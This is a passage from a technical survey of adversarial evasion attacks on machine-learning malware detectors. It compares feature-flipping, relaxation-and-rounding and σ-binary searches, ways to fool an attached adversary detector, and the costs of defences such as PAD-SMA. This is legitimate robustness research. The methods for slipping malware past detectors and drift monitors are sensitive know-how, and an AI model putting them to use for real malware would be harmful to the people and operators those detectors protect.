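Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ, is the natural measure of change for binary features. The $L_\infty$ distance is 1 whether one entry changes or all of them do, so it is useless as a limit. Grosse and colleagues therefore limit the number of changes instead.

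Even a small Hamming distance leaves too many candidates to try. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four features out of 10,000.

### What a gradient misses about a whole flip

The gradient gives the slope of the score at the current point, while a flip moves the entry all the way from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector's score depends on one absent feature as

$$s(x_1) = 1 - x_1 + 3\max(x_1 - 0.5,\ 0),$$

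where a positive score means malicious. The slope at 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts that adding the feature will lower the score from 1 to 0. In fact the slope changes to 2 halfway, and the score rises to 1.5.

Flipping one feature can also change the effect of flipping another. With the score $1 - 0.4(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\ 0)$, adding either feature alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, but adding both raises it to 1.7. *EvA* (2025) describes both problems for attacks on graph classifiers, where each entry of the adjacency matrix records whether two nodes are connected.

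Research on graphs also offers a partial remedy. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) identifies inaccurate gradients as the main obstacle to using image attacks on graphs, and replaces them with integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path. In the first example, the slope is −1 for half of the path and 2 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, which is exactly how much the score rises.

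To find the effect of flipping a single binary feature, it is easier to flip it and run the network once than to sample points between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features, testing every flip takes 10,000 forward passes, whereas one backward pass estimates the effects of all of them. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) therefore uses the ordinary gradient to pick a short list of candidates and samples points between 0 and 1 only for those.

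### Masks

A mask is a list of the features that a search may change. Removing a feature might stop the malware from working, so most searches only add features. Their mask contains every feature that is currently 0. Grosse and colleagues narrow the mask further to features that an app declares in its manifest file, which leaves about 234,000 of Drebin's features.

The mask can determine the result of a search. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which attackers could only add features. One entrant submitted a network without negative weights, so adding a feature could never lower a file's maliciousness score. Three gradient-based searches each had an evasion rate of 5.4% against it, exactly the share of unmodified malicious files that it missed. This protection applies only to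 additions, since removing features could still lower the score. The network was also somewhat less accurate on unmodified files than an ordinary one.

The point at which the search applies the mask also matters. Suppose removing a present feature would lower the score by 0.5, while adding an absent one would lower it by 0.3. If the search applies the mask before choosing a feature, it adds the absent one. If it applies the mask afterwards, it removes the present feature and the mask puts it back. The input is then unchanged, so the search gets stuck making the same choice at every step.

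### Flipping features one at a time

The saliency-map method, the feature-picking search that failed against defensive distillation, began as an attack on images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the derivative of every class output $F_j$ with respect to every input, and rate each pixel by

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

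A pixel's rating is zero if brightening it would lower the target class's output or raise the total output of the other classes. The search picks the pixels with the highest ratings, changes them by the full range, recomputes the derivatives and repeats.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the method rates pairs of pixels. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target output and 0.1 for the other outputs combined, and a second has derivatives of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but the pair's summed derivatives are 4.5 and −5.9, which give it a rating of about 26.6.

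On MNIST, the method reached the chosen label in 97.1% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method never needs rounding, because it sets every pixel it changes to its lowest or highest value.

The rating is simpler for a malware detector with two classes. If its outputs are probabilities, they sum to one, so the benign probability rises exactly as fast as the malicious one falls. The two factors are then the same size, so the best feature is the one with the largest derivative of the benign probability, and there is no longer any reason to rate features in pairs.

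Grosse and colleagues use this simpler rule. Their search adds the permitted feature with the largest positive derivative, recomputes the gradient at the new binary vector, and repeats until the detector's label changes. The search fails if the label has not changed after 20 additions, or earlier if no derivative is positive. Malicious apps in Drebin have 62 features on average, and three quarters have no more than 83, so an average app stays within the usual range even after 20 additions.

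Recomputing the gradient after each flip corrects some of the gradient's errors. If a flip raises the malicious score, the search computes the next gradient from the actual result, not the predicted one. But it never removes that feature, so the mistake uses up one of its 20 additions.

Against the main design, which had two hidden layers of 200 units, the search evaded detection for 63% to 78% of the malicious apps, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. Across all designs, the rate ranged from 35% to 84%. The average number of additions was higher for networks that were harder to evade, which suggests that failed searches count as 20 additions in these averages. If so, successful searches averaged about 11 additions on one of the main networks, which had a success rate of 63% and an overall average of 14.5.

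### Relaxing the vector and rounding it back

The other approach lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1, which is called relaxation in optimisation theory. It then runs an ordinary continuous search and rounds each entry to 0 or 1 at the end.

Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1, and adding any one of ten absent features would lower the score by 0.3. As before, a score of zero or below counts as success. The successful relaxed vector with the smallest $L_2$ distortion sets each of the ten features to $1/(10 \times 0.3) \approx 0.33$, which brings the score to zero. Its distortion is 1.05, but it doesn't correspond to a real app, because an app either has a feature or doesn't.

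| Method | Features added | Score | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed solution, not rounded | ten, each by 0.33 | 0 | not a valid vector |
| Round at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Round at 0.3 | 10 | −2 | yes |
| Round at random | 3.3 on average | 0 on average | 44% of the time |
| Add one at a time until the label changes | 4 | −0.2 | yes |

A fixed threshold treats the ten features alike, so it adds either none or all of them. Random rounding sets an entry of 0.33 to 1 with probability one third. It succeeds only if at least four of the ten round up, which happens 44% of the time, and then it adds 4.7 features on average. Adding one feature at a time and checking the label requires exactly four, the minimum.

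The search can go past the boundary to leave more room for rounding. With a confidence margin of 0.2, the relaxed search sets each feature to 0.4, and random rounding succeeds 62% of the time. With a margin above 0.5, every feature exceeds 0.5, so rounding at 0.5 adds all ten.

A sparser solution loses less when rounded. Setting three features to 1 and a fourth to 0.33 also brings the relaxed score to zero. Rounding at 0.5 sets the fourth to 0 and leaves a score of 0.1, so the attack still fails, but it needs only one more flip.

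Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues mostly avoided the rounding problem in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018). They represented Windows programs by 22,761 possible calls to system functions and ran 50 sign steps of size 0.02. If a feature's derivative always favours adding it, the feature reaches exactly 1 and rounding doesn't change it. They also had no distortion term to hold entries at small fractions.

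They compared a fixed and a random threshold with two methods that flip features directly. In each step, bit gradient ascent flips every feature whose derivative is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives, while bit coordinate ascent flips only the feature with the largest derivative. The table gives evasion rates against an undefended network.

| Search | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| No changes | 8.1% |
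| Sign steps, fixed threshold | 99.7% |
| Sign steps, random threshold | 99.7% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 99.7% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 41.7% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 99.7% |

The choice of threshold made no difference, but the searches could add any number of features. A sign step moves every feature with a favourable derivative, including those with almost no effect, so these results don't show how well rounding works when the number of changes matters.

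The gap between the last two rows is surprising, because both methods flip one feature at a time. Al-Dujaili and colleagues point out that one method maximises the detector's loss while the other maximises the benign output. But because the two probabilities sum to one, both objectives rank absent features in the same order. The gap may be due to the mask, because the printed formula for bit coordinate ascent chooses among all features and only then restores the original ones, so the search can get stuck as described above. Grosse and colleagues choose only among features that may be added. A different limit on the number of flips could also have contributed.

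### Rounding pixels

Images have a milder version of this problem. A stored pixel must be one of 256 grey levels, but the search treats it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to the nearest level after the search.

Rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, but can move a binary feature by 0.5. The pixel errors still add up across an image. If they are spread evenly over their range, the typical error is about 0.0011 per value, which gives an $L_2$ length of 0.063 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. This is almost a fifth of the average distortion of 0.33 that the search by Carlini and Wagner requires.

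Rounding has a much smaller effect on the score, because the errors point in random directions and mostly cancel. On a linear classifier, rounding would typically shift the score by about 0.3% as much as the perturbation does. In the ten-feature example, random rounding typically shifts it by 45% as much.

Still, a minimum-norm attack stops so close to the boundary that the tiny shift from rounding can restore the correct label. When it does, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel at a time to a neighbouring level until the attack works again, and this repair never failed. They note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1, since a change of that size spans about 25 levels. Rounding became a concern only when searches found much smaller perturbations.

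### Searching only binary vectors

Verwer and colleagues object to relaxation because the loss at a fractional point can poorly predict the loss after rounding. Their search, which won the attack track of the contest, visits only binary vectors and uses the gradient to find candidate bits to flip.

The search flips features in batches because a good solution sometimes takes hundreds of flips, and making them one at a time would be slow. It starts by flipping the eight permitted features with the largest gradients and computes the real loss of the resulting vector. If the loss has moved in the attacker's favour, the search keeps the flips and doubles the number for the next step. Otherwise, it rejects them and halves the number. It stops when a single flip does not help.

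If a feature has a misleading slope, or two features cancel each other, checking the real loss exposes the problem before the search accepts the flips. The search then retries the useful features in smaller groups. The search can still stop at a vector that no single suggested flip improves, so Verwer and colleagues also tried random jumps and restarts from vectors that resemble benign files.

The table gives evasion rates against two hardened networks, one trained on randomly rounded adversarial examples and the other on examples from bit gradient ascent.

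| Search | Trained on rounded examples | Trained on bit gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Sign steps with random rounding | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Binary search, plain | 42.4% | 53.8% |
| Binary search with random jumps | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Binary search with restarts | 61.7% | 90.8% |

The first network had learned to resist random rounding specifically, so the 8.0% understates how well relaxation works in general. The second network had not, but the plain binary search still evaded detection more than twice as often as the rounding search did. The rounding search ran for 50 steps, while the binary searches continued until they stopped improving, so unequal computation may explain some of the difference.

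### σ-binary

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi keep the relaxation but add checks on binary vectors. Their attack, σ-binary, also tries to change as few features as possible. For a detector with malicious logit $z_1$ and benign logit $z_0$, it minimises

$$\max(z_1 - z_0,\ -\kappa) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The sum is the smooth count from σ-zero, which on a nearly binary perturbation approximates the Hamming distance. Each iteration works as follows:

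1. Update the perturbation as in σ-zero, with a normalised gradient step, clipping and an adaptive threshold that removes small changes.
2. Round a copy of the perturbation to a binary vector. Save it if it evades the detector with fewer flips than any before.
3. If the objective has stopped changing, adjust the confidence margin $\kappa$ and continue.

The relaxed perturbation itself stays unrounded, so a bad rounding doesn't disturb the search.

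The margin $\kappa$ ranges from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. When the relaxed input already evades the detector, a negative margin makes the adversarial loss flatten just before the boundary, and the distortion term can then remove changes. A positive margin pushes the input further across the boundary. In the ten-feature example, the relaxed changes add up to 3.33 with a margin of zero and to 4 with a margin of 0.2, which matches the best binary solution. The right margin depends on how much each flip changes the score, so it helps to try several.

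### What dividing by the number of features implies

Dividing the count by $d$ fixes the weight $c$ between the two terms at $d$, as in σ-zero. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, whose vectors have $d = 10{,}000$, say instead that the division removes the need to tune a weight.

At this weight, the distortion term adds only about 0.001 to the objective for ten whole flips. If the ten-feature example were part of a 10,000-feature vector, adding one useful feature would lower the adversarial loss by 0.3 and raise the distortion term by 0.0001, a ratio of 3,000 to 1.

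The slopes are similarly unequal. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, as in σ-zero, the distortion term never rises faster than about 0.002 per unit of change. So until the input reaches the required margin, the term can hold back only features whose effect on the score is even weaker, and the other features move as if distortion were not penalized.

Once the adversarial loss is flat, the distortion term is the only source of a gradient, and dividing the gradient by its largest entry scales even a tiny gradient up to a full step. The search therefore alternates between steps based mostly on the adversarial loss, which cross the boundary, and steps based mostly on distortion, which remove changes. This can work well, but it doesn't balance the two terms as the formula suggests.

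The weight $c$ also depends on how the researcher builds the vector. Adding 10,000 features that no app has would double $c$ without changing the detector's decisions. With all of Drebin's features, $c$ would be 545,333. The penalty therefore does little to select a small set of features on the way to the boundary, and the method relies on the threshold and the rounding to do this.

### Prioritised rounding

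Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's rounding rule starts from the original vector and sorts the features by the size of their relaxed change, leaving out those below a small cut-off. It then flips the features one at a time, largest change first, running the detector after each flip and stopping as soon as the label is no longer malicious. They write that the rule also accounts for each feature's importance to the model, but the printed algorithm sorts by size alone.

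In the ten-feature example, this takes four flips and succeeds. The relaxed changes are all equal there, so any order would do.

To test prioritised rounding, they ran two continuous searches, Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ search and σ-zero, on malicious Android apps. They rounded the results with this rule and with two older ones, a fixed threshold and random rounding. The table compares the success rate of prioritised rounding with that of the better older rule, with no limit on the number of flips.

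| Network | Search | Prioritised rounding | Next best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 49.45% |
| Undefended | σ-zero | 100% | 94.88% |
| Trained on randomly rounded examples | Carlini and Wagner | 68.36% | 26.10% |
| Trained on randomly rounded examples | σ-zero | 85.95% | 78.64% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | Carlini and Wagner | 65.37% | 37.18% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | σ-zero | 92.56% | 81.31% |

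The gains are much larger for Carlini and Wagner's search, as the ten-feature example suggests. An $L_2$ search leaves many small fractional changes and stops close to the boundary, whereas σ-zero reduces the perturbation to a few large changes. On the undefended network, σ-zero lost almost nothing from prioritised rounding. Random rounding was the worst choice for it, probably because it can drop necessary features. If a perturbation has ten changes of 0.9 each, random rounding keeps all ten only 35% of the time.

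How close to the boundary a search stops also depends on its settings. Projected gradient descent with $L_2$ steps, which does not try to minimise the perturbation, reached 89.21% after prioritised rounding on the network trained on rounded examples, compared with 68.36% for Carlini and Wagner's search. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute the difference to how far each search goes past the boundary. A larger confidence margin might therefore have kept many more of Carlini and Wagner's examples adversarial after rounding.

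### How much comes from querying the detector

Unlike the two older rules, prioritised rounding uses the detector's label, which it checks after every flip. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report no experiment that separates the effect of these checks from the effect of the order of the flips.

Prioritised rounding is threshold rounding with a separate threshold for each app, which it finds by querying the detector. For example, flipping the five features with the largest relaxed changes is the same as rounding at a threshold between the fifth-largest and sixth-largest changes. If rounding at 0.5 succeeds and the cut-off for prioritised rounding is no higher than 0.5, prioritised rounding either produces the same vector or stops earlier with fewer flips.

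The query-based rule can never do worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. It does better because it can continue below 0.5 and stops once the attack succeeds. The order of the flips cannot explain its lead, since both rules favour the largest changes. A lower fixed threshold would also allow flips below 0.5, without any queries, but it would make unnecessary ones. In the ten-feature example, a threshold of 0.3 also succeeds, but with ten flips instead of four.

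Random rounding also benefits from queries. On the ten-feature example, a single attempt succeeds 44% of the time, while five independent attempts, each followed by a check of the label, succeed at least once 95% of the time. If random rounding were given as many queries as prioritised rounding, the gap might be much smaller than 68% against 26%.

The same question applies to σ-binary as a whole. On the network trained on rounded examples, it succeeded for 99.45% of the apps, while σ-zero with prioritised rounding reached 85.95%. But σ-zero's output was rounded only once, at the end, whereas σ-binary rounds at every step, for up to 10,000 steps, and keeps the best result. If each rounding takes about ten flips, a full run adds roughly 100,000 label checks per app. The changing margin may also have helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

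These queries are legitimate in a white-box test, where the tester has the model and can run it freely. Grosse and colleagues' method also checks the label after every flip, so it is the natural baseline for σ-binary. On a linear classifier, the two methods should choose nearly the same features, because the smallest $L_2$ perturbation is proportional to the gradient and sorting by relaxed change gives the same order as sorting by gradient.

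On a network, the relaxed search can account for curvature and interactions that a single gradient misses. The closest available comparison is with projected gradient descent using $L_1$ steps, which change only the features with the largest gradients. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi do not list its results as rounded, so it probably flips whole features. On the network trained on rounded examples, projected gradient descent succeeded for more apps (79.96%) than Carlini and Wagner's search with prioritised rounding. On the network trained on a mixture of attacks, it succeeded for about half as many apps as their search (32.76%). Relaxation therefore seems to help against some networks and not others, at least with a single rounding at the end.

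## Evading a malware classifier and an adversary detector together

Some defences add an adversary detector, a second model that flags inputs that look adversarial. If it doesn't flag an app, the system keeps the malware detector's label. If it flags an app that the malware detector classifies as benign, the system either sets the app aside for further analysis (deferred mode) or labels it malicious (conservative mode). An attacker therefore has to evade both models at once, which adds a second loss and a second weight to the search.

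### Two losses and their weight

Let $m$ be the malicious logit minus the benign one, and let $a$ be the adversary detector's score minus its threshold. An altered input evades both models if $m$ and $a$ are both zero or less. The obvious objective to minimize is $m + C \cdot a$, where the weight $C$ sets the importance of the adversary detector. However, the search can keep lowering one score long after it has fooled that model, while the other model still catches the input. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) calls this perturbation waste.

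The table shows three possible end points of a search. Only the second one succeeds.

| The input fools | $m$ | $a$ | Sum, $C=1$ | Sum, $C=4$ | Sum with floors at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the malware detector only | −6 | 1 | −5 | −2 | $C$ |
| both | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| the adversary detector only | 1 | −2 | −1 | −7 | 1 |

The plain sum is lowest in the first row when $C = 1$ and in the third row when $C = 4$. It is never lowest in the second row, because the second row's sum is below the first's only if $C$ is above 3.67 and below the third's only if $C$ is below 1. If negative scores are instead counted as zero, the second row has the lowest sum for every positive $C$.

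This is why Jafari and Shameli-Sendi cap the two losses separately in σ-binary, their attack on binary feature vectors. With an adversary detector present, it minimises

$$\max(m,\ -\kappa_1) + C \cdot \max(a,\ -\kappa_2) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

The last term is the smooth count of changed features, multiplied by its fixed weight. The confidence margins $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ have to be small for the caps to work. If both were 5, the first row of the table would again have the lower value at $C = 1$, −4 compared with −1.

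With floors at zero and no distortion term, any input that fools both models minimises the objective, whatever $C$ is. Gradient descent may still not find such an input. Suppose the adversary detector already flags the input, and adding a feature lowers $m$ at a rate of 1 and raises $a$ at a rate of 0.5. The search adds the feature only if $C$ is below 2, even if a later change could have offset the rise in $a$. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the weight has to suit both the start and the end of a search, and sometimes no single value does.

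Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore run the whole search inside an outer loop that bisects $C$ for up to four rounds to find the smallest value that works. This is less straightforward than bisecting $c$ for a single model, because the adversary detector tends to catch the input when $C$ is small and the malware detector tends to catch it when $C$ is large. After a failure, the search can tell which way to move $C$ only if it records which model caught the input.

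Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the weight. At each step, their search works on the classifier if the input is still classified correctly, and on the adversary detector otherwise. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the last one, so a second version removes the part of each step that would affect the other model. For example, let the gradient of the classifier's loss be $(1,\ 0)$ and that of the detector's score $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$. A unit step against the first gradient lowers the classifier's loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 0.8. Removing the part of the first gradient that lies along the second leaves $(0.36,\ 0.48)$. A step against this vector lowers the classifier's loss by 0.36 and, to a first approximation, does not change the detector's score.

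They used these methods to break four published defences for images. One was the Honeypot defence, which had a reported attack success rate of 2%. The new attack succeeded every time under the same size limit.

### Ten detectors and what the attacker knows

An oblivious attack tries to fool only the classifier, while an adaptive attack tries to fool the adversary detector as well. The distinction matters because a detector can be very good at recognising adversarial examples from a search that doesn't try to evade it.

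In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used their $L_2$ search to test ten detectors from seven papers in both ways. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the search ignored the detector. One detector, which inspected the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, had caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger $L_2$ search, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

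The adaptive search defeated all ten detectors. The table gives the average $L_2$ distance to an adversarial example for five of them. A larger distance means the detector made the attack harder.

| How the detector works | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
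| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are randomly switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The extra-class detector caught 98.5% of the MNIST adversarial examples made without taking it into account, but a search adapted to the detector succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion. The density detector nearly doubled the distortion needed on MNIST but was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the original images.

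For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss with a floor, as σ-binary later did. The loss stopped counting once an input looked more typical than half of the training images. For the separate detection network, they combined the two models into one classifier with an additional class, "adversarial", whose logit is

$$(Z_D + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j,$$

where $Z_D$ is positive when the detector flags the input. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, a detector logit of 0.5 gives the extra class 12, so it wins, and −0.5 gives it 4, so it loses. The usual logit margin compares the target with its strongest rival, so the search automatically works on whichever obstacle is larger and needs no second weight.

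The same construction failed at first against the detector based on random switching, which still caught 60% of the examples. The detector computes its score from probabilities, so no single weight suited the resulting loss. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the logit margin over several randomly thinned copies of the network, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. An adaptive attack can fail because its loss is poorly chosen, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

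### AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA

Two of the stronger defences for Android malware rely on adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had found that a network trained on one attack does not resist the others. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, responded by training on a mixture of attacks. For every malicious app, they run several versions of projected gradient descent and train on the result with the highest loss. They also let the attacks draw on all permitted changes at once, since having more options never weakens an ideal attack. Later papers call this defence AT-MaxMA. Li and Li acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to attacks that imitate benign apps and to repeated use of the same mixture.

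*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAD-SMA, which trains a malware detector and an adversary detector together on adversarial examples built to fool both. At each iteration, the training attack computes an $L_1$, an $L_2$ and an $L_\infty$ step, rounds the results, and keeps the most damaging one.

An attacker facing PAD-SMA tries to maximise the malware detector's loss minus $\lambda$ times the adversary detector's score. The adversary detector's score is convex in the input, so it curves upwards in every direction. Subtracting enough of it makes the whole objective curve downwards, leaving a single peak, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower one. For example, if the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most 2 and the score at a rate of at least 1, any $\lambda$ above 2 is enough. Li and colleagues argue that PAD-SMA therefore trains against nearly the strongest possible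 attack, and that a network which withstands it will also withstand weaker ones.

This argument has gaps. An attacker can choose a smaller $\lambda$, for which Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem may have many peaks. They expect training to make the malware detector smoother and so force attackers towards larger values. But when they measured the curvature on MalScan, one of their two Android app datasets, the objective still curved upwards in some directions.

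The convergence guarantee is also very weak at realistic settings. After $T$ steps on $d$ features, the theorem says that the remaining gap to the best attack is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot r\right)$$

of the original gap, where $r$ depends on the two curvatures and is never above 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, this guarantees that the search closes about 1% of the gap. Guaranteeing even half would take about 7,000 steps. A search may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that training came close to the worst case.

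Their experiments looked more convincing. On MalScan, PAD-SMA kept an accuracy of at least 83.45% on malicious apps against 15 adaptive gradient-based attacks. They also tried a mimicry attack, which copies the features of benign apps and checks whether the result evades detection. Accuracy was 83.68% when the attack had one benign app to copy from, 59.94% with 10, and 53.68% with 30.

### Eight defences under σ-binary

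Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested PAD-SMA, AT-MaxMA and six other defences on MalScan apps, represented by their 10,000 most frequent features. The search had white-box access to both models and ran for 10,000 steps at each value of $C$. They set the adversary detectors' thresholds high enough to flag only 5% of the validation apps.

Four of the eight defences attach an adversary detector to an ordinary network. Kernel density estimation (KDE) is a version of the density detector from the 2017 study, and DNN+ is a version of the extra-class detector from the same study. Dense layer analysis (DLA) reads the network's inner activations, and Bryniarski and colleagues had broken it on images. ICNN uses PAD-SMA's convex detector without the adversarial training. AT-rFGSM, one of the other four defences, uses adversarial training on a single attack that takes repeated sign steps with random rounding.

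The table gives attack success rates in conservative mode, where the system counts a flagged app as malicious.

| Defence | Oblivious, no limit | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
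| ICNN | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | – | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

Adding a convex adversary detector to an ordinary network was of little use without the training. At ten changes, attacks succeeded as often against ICNN as against the undefended network.

PAD-SMA has by far the largest gap between the two kinds of test. In the oblivious test, the search fooled its malware detector on every app, but the adversary detector flagged 96.68% of the results. When the search also targeted the adversary detector, it succeeded on 94.56% of the apps. Li and colleagues had reported the same oblivious success rate, 3.32%, for their own mixture of attacks, so the two papers' results match on that test and differ only on adaptive attacks.

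AT-MaxMA resists small changes best, even though it has no adversary detector. A successful attack on it typically needed 30 changes, compared with 13 for PAD-SMA and 4 for the undefended network. Without a limit on changes, PAD-SMA does slightly better, by about two percentage points. Which of these columns matters most depends on whether an attacker could make 50 changes to a working app.

The reported number of malicious apps does not match the size of the test set. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report 11,583 malicious apps and a random 20% test set, which should contain about 2,317 of them, but they attack 3,104. Li and colleagues report the same total and have 3,100 malicious test apps. Both test sets probably come from the larger original collection in *MalScan* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which contains 15,430 malicious apps, since a fifth of that is 3,086. This would not change the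 success rates, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which apps were used.

### Why the earlier test was so much more favourable

An accuracy of 83.45% corresponds to an attack success rate of 16.55%, far below 94.56%. The new attack accounts for only part of the difference, because older attacks also did much better in the second evaluation. The table gives success rates against PAD-SMA on MalScan.

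| Attack | Li and colleagues | Jafari and Shameli-Sendi |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, $L_1$ steps | 15.13% | 69.14% |
| Projected gradient descent, $L_2$ steps | 4.10% | 79.90% |
| Projected gradient descent, $L_\infty$ steps | 0.55% | 75.52% |
| Mimicry | 46.32% | 67.20% |

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the gradient attacks for 10,000 steps, compared with 100 to 500 in the earlier paper, and tuned them for each defence. They also rounded the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ results with their prioritised rule. Better rounding cannot explain the whole difference, since the success rate of the $L_1$ attack, which they do not list as rounded, rose by 54 percentage points. The two groups may have trained somewhat different copies of PAD-SMA, so the comparison is not exact.

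The earlier results already contained signs that the adaptive searches were weak. Li and colleagues' stepwise mixture succeeded on 3.32% of the apps when it ignored the adversary detector and on 2.52% when it took the detector into account. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the oblivious attack, so knowing about the detector should never lower the success rate. Five attacks based on Bryniarski and colleagues' method left PAD-SMA's accuracy at 99.65%, the same as with no attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the concave shape of the problem, but the later results make it look more likely that the five searches failed.

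Their adaptive objective was also a plain weighted sum, with no floor under either term. They tried eleven weights between $10^{-5}$ and $10^5$ for each app, but there may be no weight that works, as in the three-row example. Neither paper tested the same search with and without the caps, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The cost in false alarms

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a detector report how often it flags ordinary inputs, preferably with the detection rate at 1% false positives. The Android defences are far from that level. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured these rates without any attack, in conservative mode for the defences that have an adversary detector:

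| Defence | Benign apps called malicious | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.13% | 2.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 1.13% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 0.77% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 2.00% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 0.81% |

Adversarial training makes a network more likely to call an app malicious, because it adds altered malware to the training data but no altered benign apps. The network then catches slightly more unaltered malware but raises about three times as many false alarms. Roughly half the apps in MalScan are malware, so results on it understate how much the extra false alarms matter where malware is rare. In a store where 1 app in 100 is malicious, checking 10,000 apps with PAD-SMA would produce 99 correct detections and about 1,030 false alarms. The undefended network would produce 98 correct detections and about 310 false alarms.

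Deferred mode lowers PAD-SMA's false-positive rate to 7.86%, but it leaves 4.56% of the apps unlabeled, and someone has to examine those by other means. More robustness would have further drawbacks. When Li and colleagues increased the weight on adversarial examples in training, accuracy against the strongest mimicry attack on Drebin rose from 74.27% to 85.27%, but the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell from about 90% to 78%.

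### Staying inconspicuous to a drift monitor

An adversary detector checks one input at a time. Operators may also run a drift monitor, which compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if the distribution has shifted. They usually use it to tell when a malware detector has become outdated, but many adversarial examples arriving close together could also trigger it.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, asked whether an attack could avoid such an alarm. They worked with feature vectors of Windows programs and added a penalty that keeps the altered features similar to the originals. The objective is again a weighted sum, with distortion used as a proxy for how conspicuous the attack is. They tried three penalties: the $L_2$ distance, a divergence that treats each feature vector as a probability distribution, and a statistic that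 compares whole batches of samples.

They measured drift in the malware detector's output probabilities, though, not in the features that the penalty protects. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.018 for the attack without a penalty and 0.012 with the $L_2$ penalty. The batch penalty raised it to as much as 0.087 and set off an alarm. In this comparison, the $L_2$ penalty reduced a signal that was already too weak to set off an alarm without it.

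The drift may also have been small because few attacks worked. The statistic limits the gap between the distributions at every probability, including one half, where the label changes. A statistic of 0.018 therefore means the attack increased the share of malware labelled benign by at most 1.8 percentage points. With the $L_2$ penalty, the increase was at most 1.2 points. Acharya and Zhang find that allowing a larger change raises both the success rate and the drift.

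By the same bound, an attack cannot change the labels of a large share of malware without visibly shifting the detector's outputs. A few evasions in a large stream would hardly move the statistic, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that none have occurred. Acharya and Zhang compared known malware with altered copies of the same files, but an operator has no such matched set and sees malware mixed with benign files, which would dilute the signal further. Output monitoring is therefore better for noticing widespread evasion than for catching individual files. Catching individual files requires checks that do not depend on the malware detector's scores.

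## From a changed feature vector to a working program

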